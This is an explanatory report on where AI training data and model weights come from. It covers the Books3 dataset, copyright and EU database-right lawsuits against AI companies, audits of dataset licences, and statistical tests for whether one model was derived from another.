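Shawn Presser, an independent American programmer, put Books3, a dataset containing the text of 196,640 books, online in October 2020. He had taken the books from a copy of Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site for pirated e-books, and converted them to plain text for training. He told journalists that he wanted independent developers to have something like the book collections behind GPT-3, which OpenAI had identified only as "Books1" and "Books2".

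That December EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, included Books3 in The Pile, a free dataset of about 825 gigabytes of text from 22 sources. Books3 made up about an eighth of it. Leo Gao, Stella Biderman and colleagues named both Presser and Bibliotik in their paper on The Pile, so readers could work out where the books had come from.

| User | How Books3 reached it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
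| Anthropic | A co-founder, Ben Mann, downloaded it in January or February 2021 | A judge's findings in the authors' lawsuit |
| Meta | As part of The Pile, for the first LLaMA | Meta's own paper |
| Bloomberg | As part of The Pile, for its financial model BloombergGPT | Bloomberg's own paper |
| MosaicML, later part of Databricks | Through RedPajama, a public imitation of LLaMA's training data | MosaicML's description of its model, which authors cited when they sued in 2024 |
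| Nvidia | Allegedly as part of The Pile | Nvidia's model pages, which authors cited when they sued in 2024 |

Judge William Alsup, who heard the case against Anthropic, found that Mann knew the books were unauthorised copies. According to Meta's paper, 4.5 per cent of LLaMA's training data came from books, counting both Books3 and out-of-copyright works from Project Gutenberg. For the larger LLaMA models, which were trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, that is about 63 billion tokens.

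Presser copied other people's books without permission to make Books3, and companies then benefited from his work in gathering and cleaning them. This wronged the books' authors and publishers. The companies did not wrong Presser, however, since he had published Books3 for anyone to use, and Meta named it in its paper.

Presser wanted Books3 to help small developers compete with OpenAI, but it also helped companies such as Meta. Training a large model on 196,640 books takes a lot of computing power, and these companies had far more of it than any volunteer. In August 2023 the main site hosting Books3 removed it after a complaint from the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers and other rights holders. The removal made the dataset harder for newcomers to get, but companies that had already trained on it kept their models. EleutherAI has since helped build the Common Pile (2025),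 a replacement for The Pile made from eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text.

### The "data laundering" argument

Andy Baio, an American technologist and blogger, argued in *AI Data Laundering* (2022) that universities and non-profit groups were shielding companies from responsibility for the data they used. In his account, researchers collect copyrighted material for a non-commercial purpose, which the law treats leniently. They publish the dataset, or a model trained on it, and a company then builds a product with it. The company may have paid for some of the research but did not scrape the data itself.

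Baio's examples included Make-A-Video, a video generator from Meta. Meta trained it partly on more than 10 million clips that researchers at the University of Oxford had scraped from the stock-footage company Shutterstock. Baio also cited Stable Diffusion, the image model that NovelAI and many hobbyists later built on. A university group in Munich developed it using computing power from the company Stability AI and data from LAION, a German non-profit that Stability AI also supported. Stability AI then sold access to the model.

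Baio argues that the research setting makes a lawsuit harder to win and responsibility harder to trace. He had good evidence of the funding and of who benefited, but less evidence that companies arranged things this way to avoid liability, as the word "laundering" suggests. Oxford's researchers had their own reasons to want video clips, and Presser had no corporate sponsor.

### What American courts have decided

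American law allows some copying without permission as fair use, depending mainly on what the copying is for and how it affects the market for the original. The three main book cases all concern companies that got books from collections other people had assembled, including Books3 and the pirate libraries that also supply ordinary readers. None of the cases concerns a university or a licensed research dataset.

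In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge Alsup considered each use of the books separately. According to National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026), the 2025 ruling found that training on lawfully acquired books and scanning printed books that Anthropic had bought were both fair use. Downloading millions of books from two pirate libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi, and keeping them in a permanent collection was not fair use. Although strangers had made the first illegal copies, Anthropic made new copies by downloading them and had to justify those itself.

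Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The settlement covers about 482,000 works, or roughly $3,100 each. Lawyers' fees, expenses and an administrative reserve take about $122 million, leaving about $2,860 per work for authors and publishers to divide. Anthropic must destroy the files it downloaded from the two libraries, subject to some duties to preserve evidence. It does not have to retrain its models, and it told the court that none of its commercially released language models was trained on those collections.

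The settlement does not include the Books3 collection. Alsup had refused to let authors sue as a group over it, largely because its poor records made it hard to match files to particular books and owners. An author whose book was in Books3 but is not on the settlement's list gets nothing from the fund. The author can still sue separately, but it may now be too late. Law360's *Anthropic Says Authors' New AI Copyright Claims Fall Flat* reports that Anthropic is relying on a three-year time limit against authors who left the settlement to bring their own claims. Mann downloaded Books3 more than five years ago, although the parties could dispute when the three years began.

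The Books3 decision partly supports Baio's practical claim. A company gained some protection because the volunteer dataset it had downloaded was badly catalogued, though nobody had planned this.

In Kadrey v. Meta, also decided in 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria took a different view of downloading. He considered Meta's downloads together with the training they were for, and found that using pirate libraries did not automatically defeat a fair use defence, but could count against a company if, for example, its downloads helped keep the libraries running. Meta won on training because the authors had not produced enough evidence that Llama harmed the market for their books. Chhabria stressed that he was ruling on their evidence, and that training on copyrighted books would often be illegal.

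The case continues over how Meta obtained the books. Meta used BitTorrent, which usually uploads pieces of a file while downloading it. In March 2026 Chhabria let the authors add a claim that Meta had contributed to other people's infringement by sharing books this way. The case was still active at the end of July, according to National Law Review, and the two sides were arguing over internal messages about torrenting. The 13 authors have also asked for permission to appeal the fair use decision, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

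Nazemian v. Nvidia has the most direct connection with The Pile and is at the earliest stage. On 5 May 2026 Judge Jon Tigar refused to dismiss the main claims. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Fails to Escape Authors’ AI Class Action Copyright Claims* (2026) reports that Tigar found the authors had plausibly alleged that Nvidia trained its Megatron 345M model on a dataset containing their books. He also allowed claims about models the authors could not yet identify. At this stage a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, would support a case, so Tigar has not ruled on whether Nvidia used the books or whether doing so would have been fair.

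Tigar also let the authors pursue a claim of contributory infringement, which means knowingly helping someone else infringe. They had alleged that Nvidia gave customers scripts that automatically downloaded The Pile and prepared it for training. Tigar dismissed a claim of vicarious infringement, which covers someone who profits from infringement they could have stopped, but he left the authors free to try again.

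They filed a new complaint on 24 November, a day after Tigar gave them permission. The complaint draws on internal documents that Nvidia handed over between April and July. *Nvidia Accused of Seeding Pirated Books via BitTorrent* (Faisal, 2026) reports the allegations that Nvidia's download tools also uploaded books to other people, and that Nvidia shared 250 million pages with Adobe. Nvidia argues that training on books is fair use, and the two sides still dispute what evidence it must produce. *NVIDIA says its lawyers disclosed a further download* (PayAuthors, 2026) reports that in October Nvidia opposed reopening the search for evidence, although its lawyers had disclosed another download made after the agreed cut-off date of 1 July 2024.

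These cases give little support to the legal half of Baio's argument. Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about how to treat downloads from pirate libraries, but both required the company to justify its own copies. A Delaware judge took a similar approach in Thomson Reuters v. Ross in February 2025. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, had trained a legal search tool partly on memos that a contractor had written using Thomson Reuters's summaries of court decisions. The judge rejected Ross's fair use defence even though the contractor had written the memos, and Ross appealed. A company that downloads a dataset from a university could still argue that the university collected it lawfully, and none of these rulings settles how much that argument would help.

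### LAION and the European research exception

The EU's 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Research organisations may copy lawfully accessible material to mine it for scientific research, and rights holders cannot opt out. Everyone else, including companies, may copy such material for mining unless the rights holder has expressly reserved the right.

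Robert Kneschke, a stock photographer, tested these exceptions by suing LAION in Hamburg for copying one of his photographs. LAION had built a public dataset of 5.85 billion links to pictures, each paired with the text that goes with the picture. To build it, LAION downloaded pictures and checked that they matched their descriptions.

LAION won in the regional court in 2024. The court also considered a version of the laundering argument, because the directive denies the research exception to an organisation if a company has decisive influence over it and preferential access to its results. Kneschke pointed to LAION's ties with commercial AI companies, but the court did not find that he had proved such influence and access.

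LAION won again on appeal in December 2025. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI & Copyright Case Tracker*, the higher court held that LAION could rely on either exception, and that both apply to training AI models. It also held that an opt-out for online material must be in a form that a program can read and act on, not just in ordinary language, and that the rights holder must prove the opt-out was valid. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) reports that Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's further appeal in September and will rule on 17 December 2026.

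LAION's research privilege does not automatically pass to its users. The dataset contains links, so a company that trains on it must download the pictures itself, and those new copies need their own legal justification. The company would normally rely on the general exception and would have to respect valid opt-outs. If the appeal court is right that this exception covers training, a company could often have lawfully collected the same pictures without LAION, so using the dataset would have saved it work but not legal trouble.

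### Icecat's lawsuit against OpenAI

Small firms that sell data, unlike Presser or LAION, have customers to lose. Icecat, a company in Amsterdam, collects product information from manufacturers, puts it into a standard format and licenses it to online shops. On 2 December 2026 it announced that it was suing OpenAI for €155 million, alleging that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on its database without a licence.

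Icecat's database contains 31 million product datasheets, and the company's revenue in 2025 was about €15 million, according to *Dutch Firm Icecat Sues OpenAI for €155 Million* (Faisal, 2026). Icecat says it lost the €155 million in licence fees over four years. That is about €39 million a year, more than twice its 2025 revenue, or €5 per datasheet over the whole period. The €155 million is Icecat's own estimate, and a court could find that OpenAI owes it money but award far less.

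Icecat's main public evidence is its server logs. In Nieuws.nl's *Icecat eist 155 miljoen euro van OpenAI om datagebruik* (2026), Icecat says that OpenAI's crawler, a program that collects web pages automatically, requested up to 1.4 million pages on some days. At that rate, a crawler could request 31 million pages in about 22 days. The logs don't show whether OpenAI kept the pages or used them for training.

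Icecat's customers may also have unintentionally given the crawler access to the data. Xinhua's *Dutch technology company sues OpenAI over alleged database and copyright infringement* (2026) reports Icecat's allegation that the crawler scraped licensees' websites. A shop that displays an Icecat datasheet puts it on the open web, where a crawler can collect it without visiting Icecat's site.

OpenAI disputes the claims and says it developed its models in line with applicable law, Faisal reports. Icecat says OpenAI rejected its complaint by citing US law and the European data mining exception. Quell (2026) reports in *Amsterdam company sues OpenAI over data sharing* that Icecat also says it tried to reach an agreement before suing and was rebuffed. The court has not set a hearing date, and the filing that began the case is not public.

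### The EU database right

Much of Icecat's case depends on the EU database right, which has no direct equivalent in the United States. Since 1996, EU law has protected anyone who makes a substantial investment in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents of a database. The maker can stop others from copying or republishing the whole database or a substantial part of it. Taking small parts repeatedly and systematically can also infringe the right. Protection lasts 15 years, and a substantial new investment can start a new period.

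The EU database right can protect a collection even if its contents aren't original. For example, it can cover a collection of 31 million datasheets, although nobody owns facts such as a television's weight and screen size. The required investment can be time and effort instead of money, so a volunteer could qualify. Presser and EleutherAI could not have used the right, however, because it belongs only to makers based in the EU.

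In a 2004 case about British horse-racing data, the EU's Court of Justice held that the EU database right depends on investment in finding and checking existing material, not in creating new material. Icecat seems to have a good claim because it gathers specifications from manufacturers. A hobbyist who generates 50,000 training examples with a model has a weaker claim, because most of the effort goes into creating them.

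In a 2021 case about a search engine for Latvian job advertisements, the court added that the copying must threaten the maker's chance of recovering the investment. Icecat's argument fits this requirement well, because Icecat says that shops pay for its datasheets and that OpenAI now earns money by giving the same information to ChatGPT's users. Icecat would still need to show that ChatGPT displaced paid licences, not just that it supplies the same facts.

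OpenAI's strongest answer may be the mining exception, which applies to the database right as well as to copyright. If OpenAI had lawful access to the pages and Icecat had not validly opted out, OpenAI could copy them for mining without a licence. Martijn Hoogeveen, Icecat's chief executive, disputes that OpenAI had lawful access. He said some of the data was behind digital security systems, according to InternetUA's *Нідерландська компанія позивається до OpenAI і вимагає €155 мільйонів компенсації* (2026). Icecat has not published evidence of this, but if it is true, the exception would probably not cover that data.

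### Whether Icecat opted out

Website owners usually opt out through robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers may visit which pages, but crawlers can ignore it. Icecat explains in *Securing Against LLMs* that its file blocks OpenAI's GPTBot and several other AI crawlers by name but allows ordinary search engines. Icecat also requires its customers to block AI crawlers on their own sites.

European courts have been strict about the form of an opt-out. The Danish housing site BoligPortal won a ruling against the company ReData in October 2025, partly because the court accepted a notice on BoligPortal's website as an effective opt-out. An appeal court overturned that part in May 2026 because the notice was written for people, not machines. According to Taylor Wessing's summary of the first ruling, the court had recognised BoligPortal's database right because of its significant investment.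 A small firm can therefore own a protected database and still be unable to stop someone from mining it.

Icecat's robots.txt file avoids that problem. In 2024, the same Amsterdam court decided a case that Dutch newspapers had brought against a company trading as HowardsHome over AI-written summaries of their articles. The court held that a robots.txt file excluding only certain AI crawlers was not a valid opt-out. But Icecat's file names GPTBot, the crawler Icecat is complaining about, so OpenAI could hardly say that the file was unclear about that crawler.

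The dates may be a bigger difficulty. A claim covering four years goes back to about the end of 2022, but OpenAI announced GPTBot in August 2023, so Icecat could not have blocked it by name much earlier than that. Icecat might have had another valid opt-out before then, but its page on robots.txt is undated and doesn't show when the company added each entry.

Icecat's customers also display its datasheets on their own websites, which makes crawling harder to block. If 1,000 shops display the same datasheet and 990 of them block GPTBot, the crawler can still collect it from any of the other ten without encountering a machine-readable objection. Icecat could argue that the shops had no power to give up its rights, and OpenAI could argue that a crawler can only follow the instructions it finds. Shops that ignored Icecat's policy may have broken their contracts, but Icecat would presumably prefer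 not to sue its customers.

A pending case at the Court of Justice of the European Union may help OpenAI. Like Company, a Hungarian web publisher, accuses Google of training its Gemini models on news articles and reproducing the articles in answers. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, proposed on 3 November that the court not answer the questions about training. He argues in the court's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) that there was no evidence that Google had trained on the articles, and that training is not an "online use" of a press publication.

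Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advises the judges to leave the question of training for another case, but he discusses it anyway. In his view, training involves copying protected works, and he appears to accept that the mining exception can cover that copying. He sees no conflict with the normal exploitation of the works and no unreasonable harm to rights holders. If the judges do decide the question and agree with him, Icecat's case would depend heavily on its opt-out.

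### Proving where the specifications came from

Icecat alleges that ChatGPT can reproduce both its product specifications and the way its database arranges them. The specifications alone are weak evidence, because the manufacturer may publish the same weight and screen size on its own site. Icecat's categories, its order of fields and any errors unique to its datasheets would be much better evidence because, like the bamboo slip data in the Llama3-V case, they are unlikely to have originated elsewhere.

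Icecat would also have to distinguish what ChatGPT learned in training from what it looks up. A chatbot with web search can copy details from a product page while answering a question, even if the page was never in its training data. Szpunar advised that retrieving news articles in this way may infringe press publishers' rights in some circumstances, but those rights don't cover product datasheets. Turning off web search before testing the model would rule out live lookups. Membership inference, which estimates from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a given text, might then help show whether Icecat's datasheets were in the training data.

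Icecat also wants the court to order OpenAI to remove the data from its models. Courts disagree about whether a model contains its training data. In November 2025 a Munich court held that ChatGPT's model contained copies of song lyrics because people could extract them. A week earlier the High Court in London had found that Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of Getty Images' photographs because it did not store them. Both decisions went to appeal. Even if Icecat wins on this point, OpenAI could more easily block answers based on the data than remove the data itself. Training spreads a datasheet's influence over many weights, so nobody can delete it from a model as they would from a database.

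### What a dataset's compiler owns

The person who compiles a dataset may own very little of what is in it. In the leading US case, Feist v. Rural (1991), the Supreme Court held that facts have no copyright, however much work it took to collect them, and that a compiler can own only an original selection or arrangement. The court found that an alphabetical telephone directory of everyone in town was not original enough.

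In an invented example, a retired teacher in Utrecht gathers 40,000 recordings of birdsong that other people have put online. She keeps the best 20,000, labels each with a species and a type of call, and writes short descriptions of 3,000 of them:

| Part of the dataset | Position in the United States | Position in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | Belong to the people who made them | The same |
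| Choice and order | Copyright if sufficiently creative | Copyright if sufficiently creative |
| Labels such as "wren, alarm call" | Facts, so probably no copyright | Probably no copyright, but the database right may stop bulk copying |
| Written descriptions | Copyright | Copyright |
| Work of collecting and checking | No separate protection | Database right if the investment is substantial |

The part of the dataset she values most may have the least protection. A model that recognises birdsong learns mainly from the recordings and labels. Her choice of recordings affects it less directly, and training programs usually shuffle their order. Her descriptions are easier to protect, but a developer could train the model without them.

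Presser had an even weaker claim to Books3, because he copied more or less everything he found and so made little creative selection for copyright to protect. American law also denies a compiler copyright in any part of a collection that uses other people's work unlawfully. If a company had presented Books3 as its own work, Presser would have had almost no grounds to sue.

Gracenote, a media data company owned by Nielsen, sued OpenAI in March 2026 over Gracenote's database describing television programmes and films. The case tests how far American law protects professional compilers. More than 1,000 editors maintain the database, according to Bloomberg Law's *Gracenote Accuses OpenAI of Infringing Media Database Copyrights* (2026). The titles and broadcast dates are facts, but the editors write the descriptions. Gracenote alleges that ChatGPT produced a near-exact copy of the database's description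 of *Game of Thrones*, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Gracenote also claims rights to the map of relationships its editors use to connect entries, and it registered the whole database with the US Copyright Office. The copied descriptions look like the stronger part of its case, because they are original writing that a court can compare side by side. Icecat has less original writing, which is partly why the European database right matters so much to it. British law has a similar right, which the parenting forum Mumsnet included in an earlier complaint against OpenAI, according to TechRadar's *Mumsnet is launching a legal complaint against OpenAI for scraping its content*.

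A dataset compiler can also rely on licence terms, but only for the parts they control. If the teacher in Utrecht tags her dataset as Apache 2.0, companies get her permission to use the labels and descriptions, but not permission from the people who made the recordings. If she forbids commercial use, her terms don't bind a company that gets the recordings from their original websites.

### How often dataset licences are missing or wrong

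Even a company that wants to follow a dataset's licence terms may struggle to find them. In *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), Shayne Longpre, Robert Mahari and colleagues audited more than 1,800 text datasets. On popular hosting sites, more than 70 per cent had no stated licence, and more than half of the stated licences put the dataset in the wrong category. The team searched the original papers and websites for the missing terms, which reduced the share without a licence to about 30 per cent. Many compilers had therefore chosen terms that were lost when someone uploaded the dataset elsewhere.

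A dataset's licence can be correct and still mislead a company that checks nothing else, because the dataset may contain other datasets with stricter terms. In *Do Not Trust Licenses You See* (2025), LG AI Research examined 2,852 popular datasets whose own licences seemed to allow commercial use. After LG traced everything they were built from and checked those terms too, only 605 (21 per cent) still did. LG used an AI system for much of the tracing and applied a cautious standard, so a lawyer might clear some of the others.

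The newest figures come from Jewitt and colleagues' 2026 audit, which included 3,338 datasets with permissive tags. Of these, 96.5 per cent did not include the licence text, and only 2.3 per cent included both the text and a copyright notice. The 96.5 per cent figure is higher than the one in the 2023 audit because Jewitt's team looked for complete documents, while Longpre's checked whether a dataset had a stated licence. The difference therefore doesn't show that licensing has got worse.

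If a small developer releases a dataset under a permissive licence without including a copyright notice, their complaint about missing credit is weaker, because a company that leaves out their name may not have broken any term of the licence.

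## Testing whether weights were copied

Copying weights is easier to test for than training on a dataset, because a derived model still contains altered versions of its source model's weights, and anyone who has both files can compare them. It is harder to decide how alike two models must be before copying becomes the best explanation. Developers use similar architectures, text and training methods, which can make their models resemble each other even without copying.

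A provenance test is a procedure for deciding whether one model descends from another. It can wrongly link unrelated models (a false positive) or miss models that are derived, so its error rates need to be known. Two public accusations, against Huawei in 2025 and Upstage in 2026, relied on comparisons whose false positive rates nobody had properly measured.

### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

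In July 2025 Yoon and colleagues, who call themselves the Honest AGI Community, alleged that Huawei had upcycled Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Their fingerprint comes from the attention block in each layer, which has four matrices (grids of weights) known as query, key, value and output. The method has four steps:

1. Calculate the standard deviation of each matrix, a measure of how spread out its weights are.
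2. Put the results for each type of matrix in order from the first layer to the last, which gives four curves per model.
3. Normalise each curve by subtracting its average and dividing by its own standard deviation, so that only the shape remains.
4. Correlate each curve with the matching curve from the other model, stretching the shorter one if the models have different numbers of layers.

A correlation of 1 means that two curves have the same shape. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, an average of 0.927. When the group compared twelve models with one another, most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The feed-forward weights of Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B also followed similar curves. The two models have different tokenizers, and the group guessed that Huawei had given random starting weights to the tokens that didn't match.

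Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed Pangu, denied the allegation within days. It said it had not made the model by further training another company's model, and had followed the licences of the open-source code it used. Readers had also found a copyright notice naming Alibaba's Qwen team in Pangu's published code. The notice is evidence that Huawei reused code, which is consistent with its statement, but it doesn't show that Huawei copied weights, because a developer can run borrowed code with its own weights.

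The weight comparison is better evidence than the notice, but how much better is unclear. Twelve models make 66 pairs, but each model appears in 11 of them, so the pairs amount to far fewer than 66 independent trials. Many of the models the group studied also came from Alibaba. The group reported no false positive rate and warned that the method might not work on models with fewer than a billion weights.

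Normalising the curves also leaves any shared trend in place. Wang and colleagues found, in their work on enlarging models, that the typical size of a model's weights tends to grow from the early layers to the late ones, and any two rising curves will correlate. For example, if the spreads in two five-layer models were 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 3, 2, 5, 4, the correlation would be 0.8.

*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) later applied the group's score to 27 pairs of unrelated models from different developers. More than half scored above 0.7, and five scored higher than the 0.927 for Pangu and Qwen. One of those five pairs, Meta's Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral 7B, scored 0.952. The paper also tested 20 known copies, each a fine-tuned version of the model it was compared with, and all scored at least 0.997.

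These figures may overstate the problem. Chen's team proposes a similar score called Trace, which uses the overall size of each matrix instead of its spread. The two measures are nearly proportional when the weights average about zero, as they usually do, so the scores should roughly agree for attention blocks. But comparing Qwen2.5-7B with Mistral 7B gives 0.931 on the Honest AGI score and 0.226 on Trace. Trace also includes the feed-forward blocks, but their correlation would have to be about −0.7 to explain the gap. Chen's team may have calculated the Honest AGI score differently from its inventors.

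A score below 0.997 doesn't rule out copying either. Pangu's documentation reports training on 13 trillion tokens, and most of the known derived models in both studies had received far less further training. That much training would probably have lowered the score even if Huawei had started from Qwen. The allegation is plausible but unproven. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-14B under Apache 2.0, which permits upcycling, so if the allegation is right, Huawei reused the weights without disclosing it, and also breached the licence if it left out the required notices. Huawei's training records could show which weights it started from.

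### Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air

Training records helped settle a similar dispute in South Korea within three days. On 1 January 2026 Ko Seok-hyun, chief executive of the start-up Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage had derived Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Ko cited a 96.8 per cent similarity between some of the models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale the numbers passing through each layer. Upstage was one of five teams in a government programme that required models trained from scratch, and the government was about to eliminate one team.

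Ko had used cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

cosine = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

LayerNorm weights normally start at 1 and mostly stay positive, so almost any two lists of them point in roughly the same direction. For example, the lists (1.0, 1.1, 0.9) and (1.1, 0.9, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The products of their matching entries add up to 1.10 + 0.99 + 0.90 = 2.99, and the squares in each list add up to 3.02, so the cosine is 2.99/3.02.

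Pearson correlation uses the same formula after subtracting each list's average. Both averages are 1, which leaves (0, 0.1, −0.1) and (0.1, −0.1, 0). The products add up to −0.01 and each list's squares add up to 0.02, so the correlation is −0.5. The two lists are almost identical by cosine similarity, but weights that are high in one tend to be low in the other.

Ko's company, Sionic AI, found the same error in its own analysis. Its *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* reports that matching layers of Solar and GLM had an average cosine similarity of 0.950 but an average Pearson correlation of only 0.01. Layers in different positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.940, so Solar's layer 10 resembled GLM's layer 30 almost as much as it resembled GLM's layer 10. If Upstage had fine-tuned GLM, matching layers should have been clearly more similar than layers in different positions.

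Sionic AI also tested a model known to derive from GLM and an unrelated model, comparisons that would have been useful before the accusation. INTELLECT-3, which its developer openly fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air, had a Pearson correlation of about 1.0 with GLM, even though fine-tuning had changed more than 90 per cent of the LayerNorm values in the first few layers. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, the unrelated model, had a correlation of about 0.02 with both Solar and GLM. But by cosine similarity, the measure Ko used, it scored about 0.99 with each in the best-matching layer, the same as Solar did with GLM. Ko's measure therefore gave as much reason to think Solar came from Phi as from GLM.

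Upstage answered the accusation the day after Ko made it. Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, showed training logs and checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government while about 2,000 watched online, according to Digital Today. Such records are good evidence because a model that starts from random weights makes very large errors at first and improves gradually, whereas one that starts from GLM's weights produces coherent text from the start. A company could fake a log, but it would be much harder to fake a series of checkpoints that matched it.

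Kim also compared the tokenizers. Solar's has about 196,000 tokens and GLM's about 150,000, and they share about 80,000. That is 41 per cent of Solar's tokens, which is the figure Kim gave, and 53 per cent of GLM's. Both are below the 70 per cent or more that he said is usual within a family of models. Kim also made a weaker argument, that because LayerNorm weights make up only about 0.0004 per cent of the model, the other 99.9996 per cent was completely different from other models. Ko had not tested those other weights, so Ko's results could not show whether they were copied.

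Ko apologised on 3 January for making the claim public before checking it further. Upstage had also corrected a licence notice for some open-source code it had borrowed, but shared code is weak evidence that weights were copied. The evidence strongly supports Upstage's account, and any similarity between the LayerNorm weights of Solar and GLM arose independently.

### How often chance would produce a match

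*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test with a known false positive rate. The test assumes that two models started from separate random weights and calculates how unlikely their similarity would be in that case.

The test relies on the fact that the units inside a feed-forward block can be in any order without affecting what the model computes. Ordinary training doesn't favour any particular order. If someone shuffles the units of a finished model, the result is a model that the same training process was equally likely to produce. Zhu's team makes T shuffled copies of one model and compares each of them, along with the unshuffled original, with the other model:

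p = (1 + number of copies at least as similar as the original) / (T + 1)

If the models are unrelated, the original is no more likely to match well than any of its shuffled copies. If one model came from the other, their units are still in the same order, and the original should match better than every copy. With 99 copies, the p-value would then be 1/100, or 0.01. If 40 of the copies matched at least as well as the original, the p-value would be 0.41, which is no evidence of a link.

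A p-value of 0.01 means that an unrelated pair of models would match this well one time in a hundred, not that copying is 99 per cent likely. Suppose a developer checks 1,000 public models, five of which descend from its own. A cut-off of 0.01 would flag those five and about ten unrelated models. Anyone searching a site as large as Hugging Face needs a much stricter cut-off, which a test using 99 copies can't provide because its p-value never falls below 0.01.

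Zhu and colleagues therefore have a faster version that needs no copies. It pairs each unit in one model's feed-forward block with its closest match in the other's, then checks how closely the matched units follow the same order in both models. Ten units can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, and each block in Llama 2-7B has 11,008 units, so even a partial match in order is extremely unlikely to occur by chance. The test then combines the evidence from all the layers.

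The team tried the test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture as Llama 2-7B, and it detected all 69 pairs that shared an origin. Most of the p-values the team lists for these pairs were too small for a computer's standard number format to hold. One of the related models was Llemma, which was built from Meta's Code Llama, which was itself built from Llama 2. Those two stages of further training used 750 billion tokens in total, 37.5 per cent as many as Llama 2's own training. The other 141 pairs gave ordinary p-values. For example, Llama 2 and the original LLaMA had a p-value of 0.60 on one version of the test and 0.25 on another.

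Unrelated models that learned from the same data are the hardest to tell from copies, so Zhu's team trained two such models. They had the same architecture and dataset, but different random starting weights and a different order of training examples. The team applied four tests at each of four points during training. The lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.027, about what chance would produce. The Pangu and Solar Open accusations both lacked this kind of check.

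The team also confirmed Mistral's statement that it made the leaked Miqu model from Llama 2. A larger version of the test linked Miqu to Llama 2-70B with a p-value too small to record, while two unrelated models of the same size had p-values of 0.57 and 0.54.

Exact p-values are only possible if both models have the same architecture and nobody has rearranged the units after training. For other cases, the team has a more robust test that first matches corresponding units in the two models. It lacks the same mathematical guarantee, but its results for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread as evenly as true p-values would be. The test still detected the link after the researchers replaced a feed-forward block with a wider one and retrained it from scratch.

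The robust test can also compare models piece by piece. It identified which layers Meta had reused from Llama 3.1-8B to make the smaller Llama 3.2-3B, and found attention weights from Mistral 7B in StripedHyena, a model with a partly different architecture. This would help if a company had copied only a small part of someone's model, which a single overall score could easily miss.

### Testing a model through its answers

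Most companies keep their weights private, so an outsider can only send queries and study the replies. Comparing how two models write is an unreliable test for copying. Zhu's team found that some unrelated models predicted text more like Llama 2 than Code Llama did, even though Code Llama was built from Llama 2.

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use the order of the source model's training data instead. A palimpsest is a parchment that someone has written over while traces of the older text remain. Similarly, language models remember recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones, and a derived model inherits this pattern. The developer of the source model carries out the test as follows:

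1. Take a random sample of examples from the source model's training data and note when each one appeared.
2. Find out how probable the suspect model considers each example.
3. Subtract the result for a model known to be unrelated, because some texts are easy for any model to predict.
4. Calculate the correlation between the remaining differences and the order of training.

Developers normally shuffle their data at random before training. An unrelated model, even one trained on exactly the same texts, should therefore not systematically assign higher probability to the texts that came later in the shuffled order. This makes the test's p-values exact, whatever data the suspect model was trained on.

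The correlation is tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. At 64 tokens per example, 5 million tokens provide about 78,000 examples. A correlation of 0.02 would then be about 5.6 standard errors from zero, and chance would produce one that large about once in 90 million tests. At $3 per million tokens, the queries would cost $15.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 models that other people had fine-tuned from two families of open models, Pythia and the Allen Institute's OLMo. They used 100,000 tokens of queries for each Pythia model and 5 million for each OLMo model. The p-value was at most about one in 100 million in all but six cases. Fine-tuning can therefore hide a model's link to its source, but three of the weakest results came from small models that had become much worse than their source at predicting ordinary text.

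The test also exposed an apparent error in the documentation for a widely used Pythia model, which says that developers trained the model on a version of The Pile without duplicates. The training order instead fitted the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰.

A chatbot service may return only text, with no probabilities. The team could still get low p-values by estimating the probabilities roughly from the replies. The test is much weaker if the developer can't choose the queries and has only text that somebody has posted. One approach needed several hundred thousand tokens before the results became consistent, so it can't be used on a few social media posts. Another worked on as few as 320 tokens from a toy model, but required retraining the last part of the source model several times.

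A small developer also needs a record of the training order, which many probably don't keep. A hobbyist who has only fine-tuned an existing model may also have too few examples to detect a weak correlation. With 5,000 examples, a correlation of 0.02 would be 1.4 standard errors from zero, and chance would produce one that large about once in 12 tests. The test would work only if the model had memorized its fine-tuning data much more strongly.

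*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that doesn't require training records. The researchers use the source model's weights to write prompts that make it almost equally likely to answer with either of two words, such as "lamp" and "river", with one slightly more likely. They do this for many pairs of words, then check whether the same word in each pair is more likely in the suspect model. An unrelated model should match on about half of the pairs. The researchers tested 463 models that had received further training and 230 with quantised weights, and report high detection rates and a false positive rate near zero. Most of the derived models the test missed had become much worse at standard tests.

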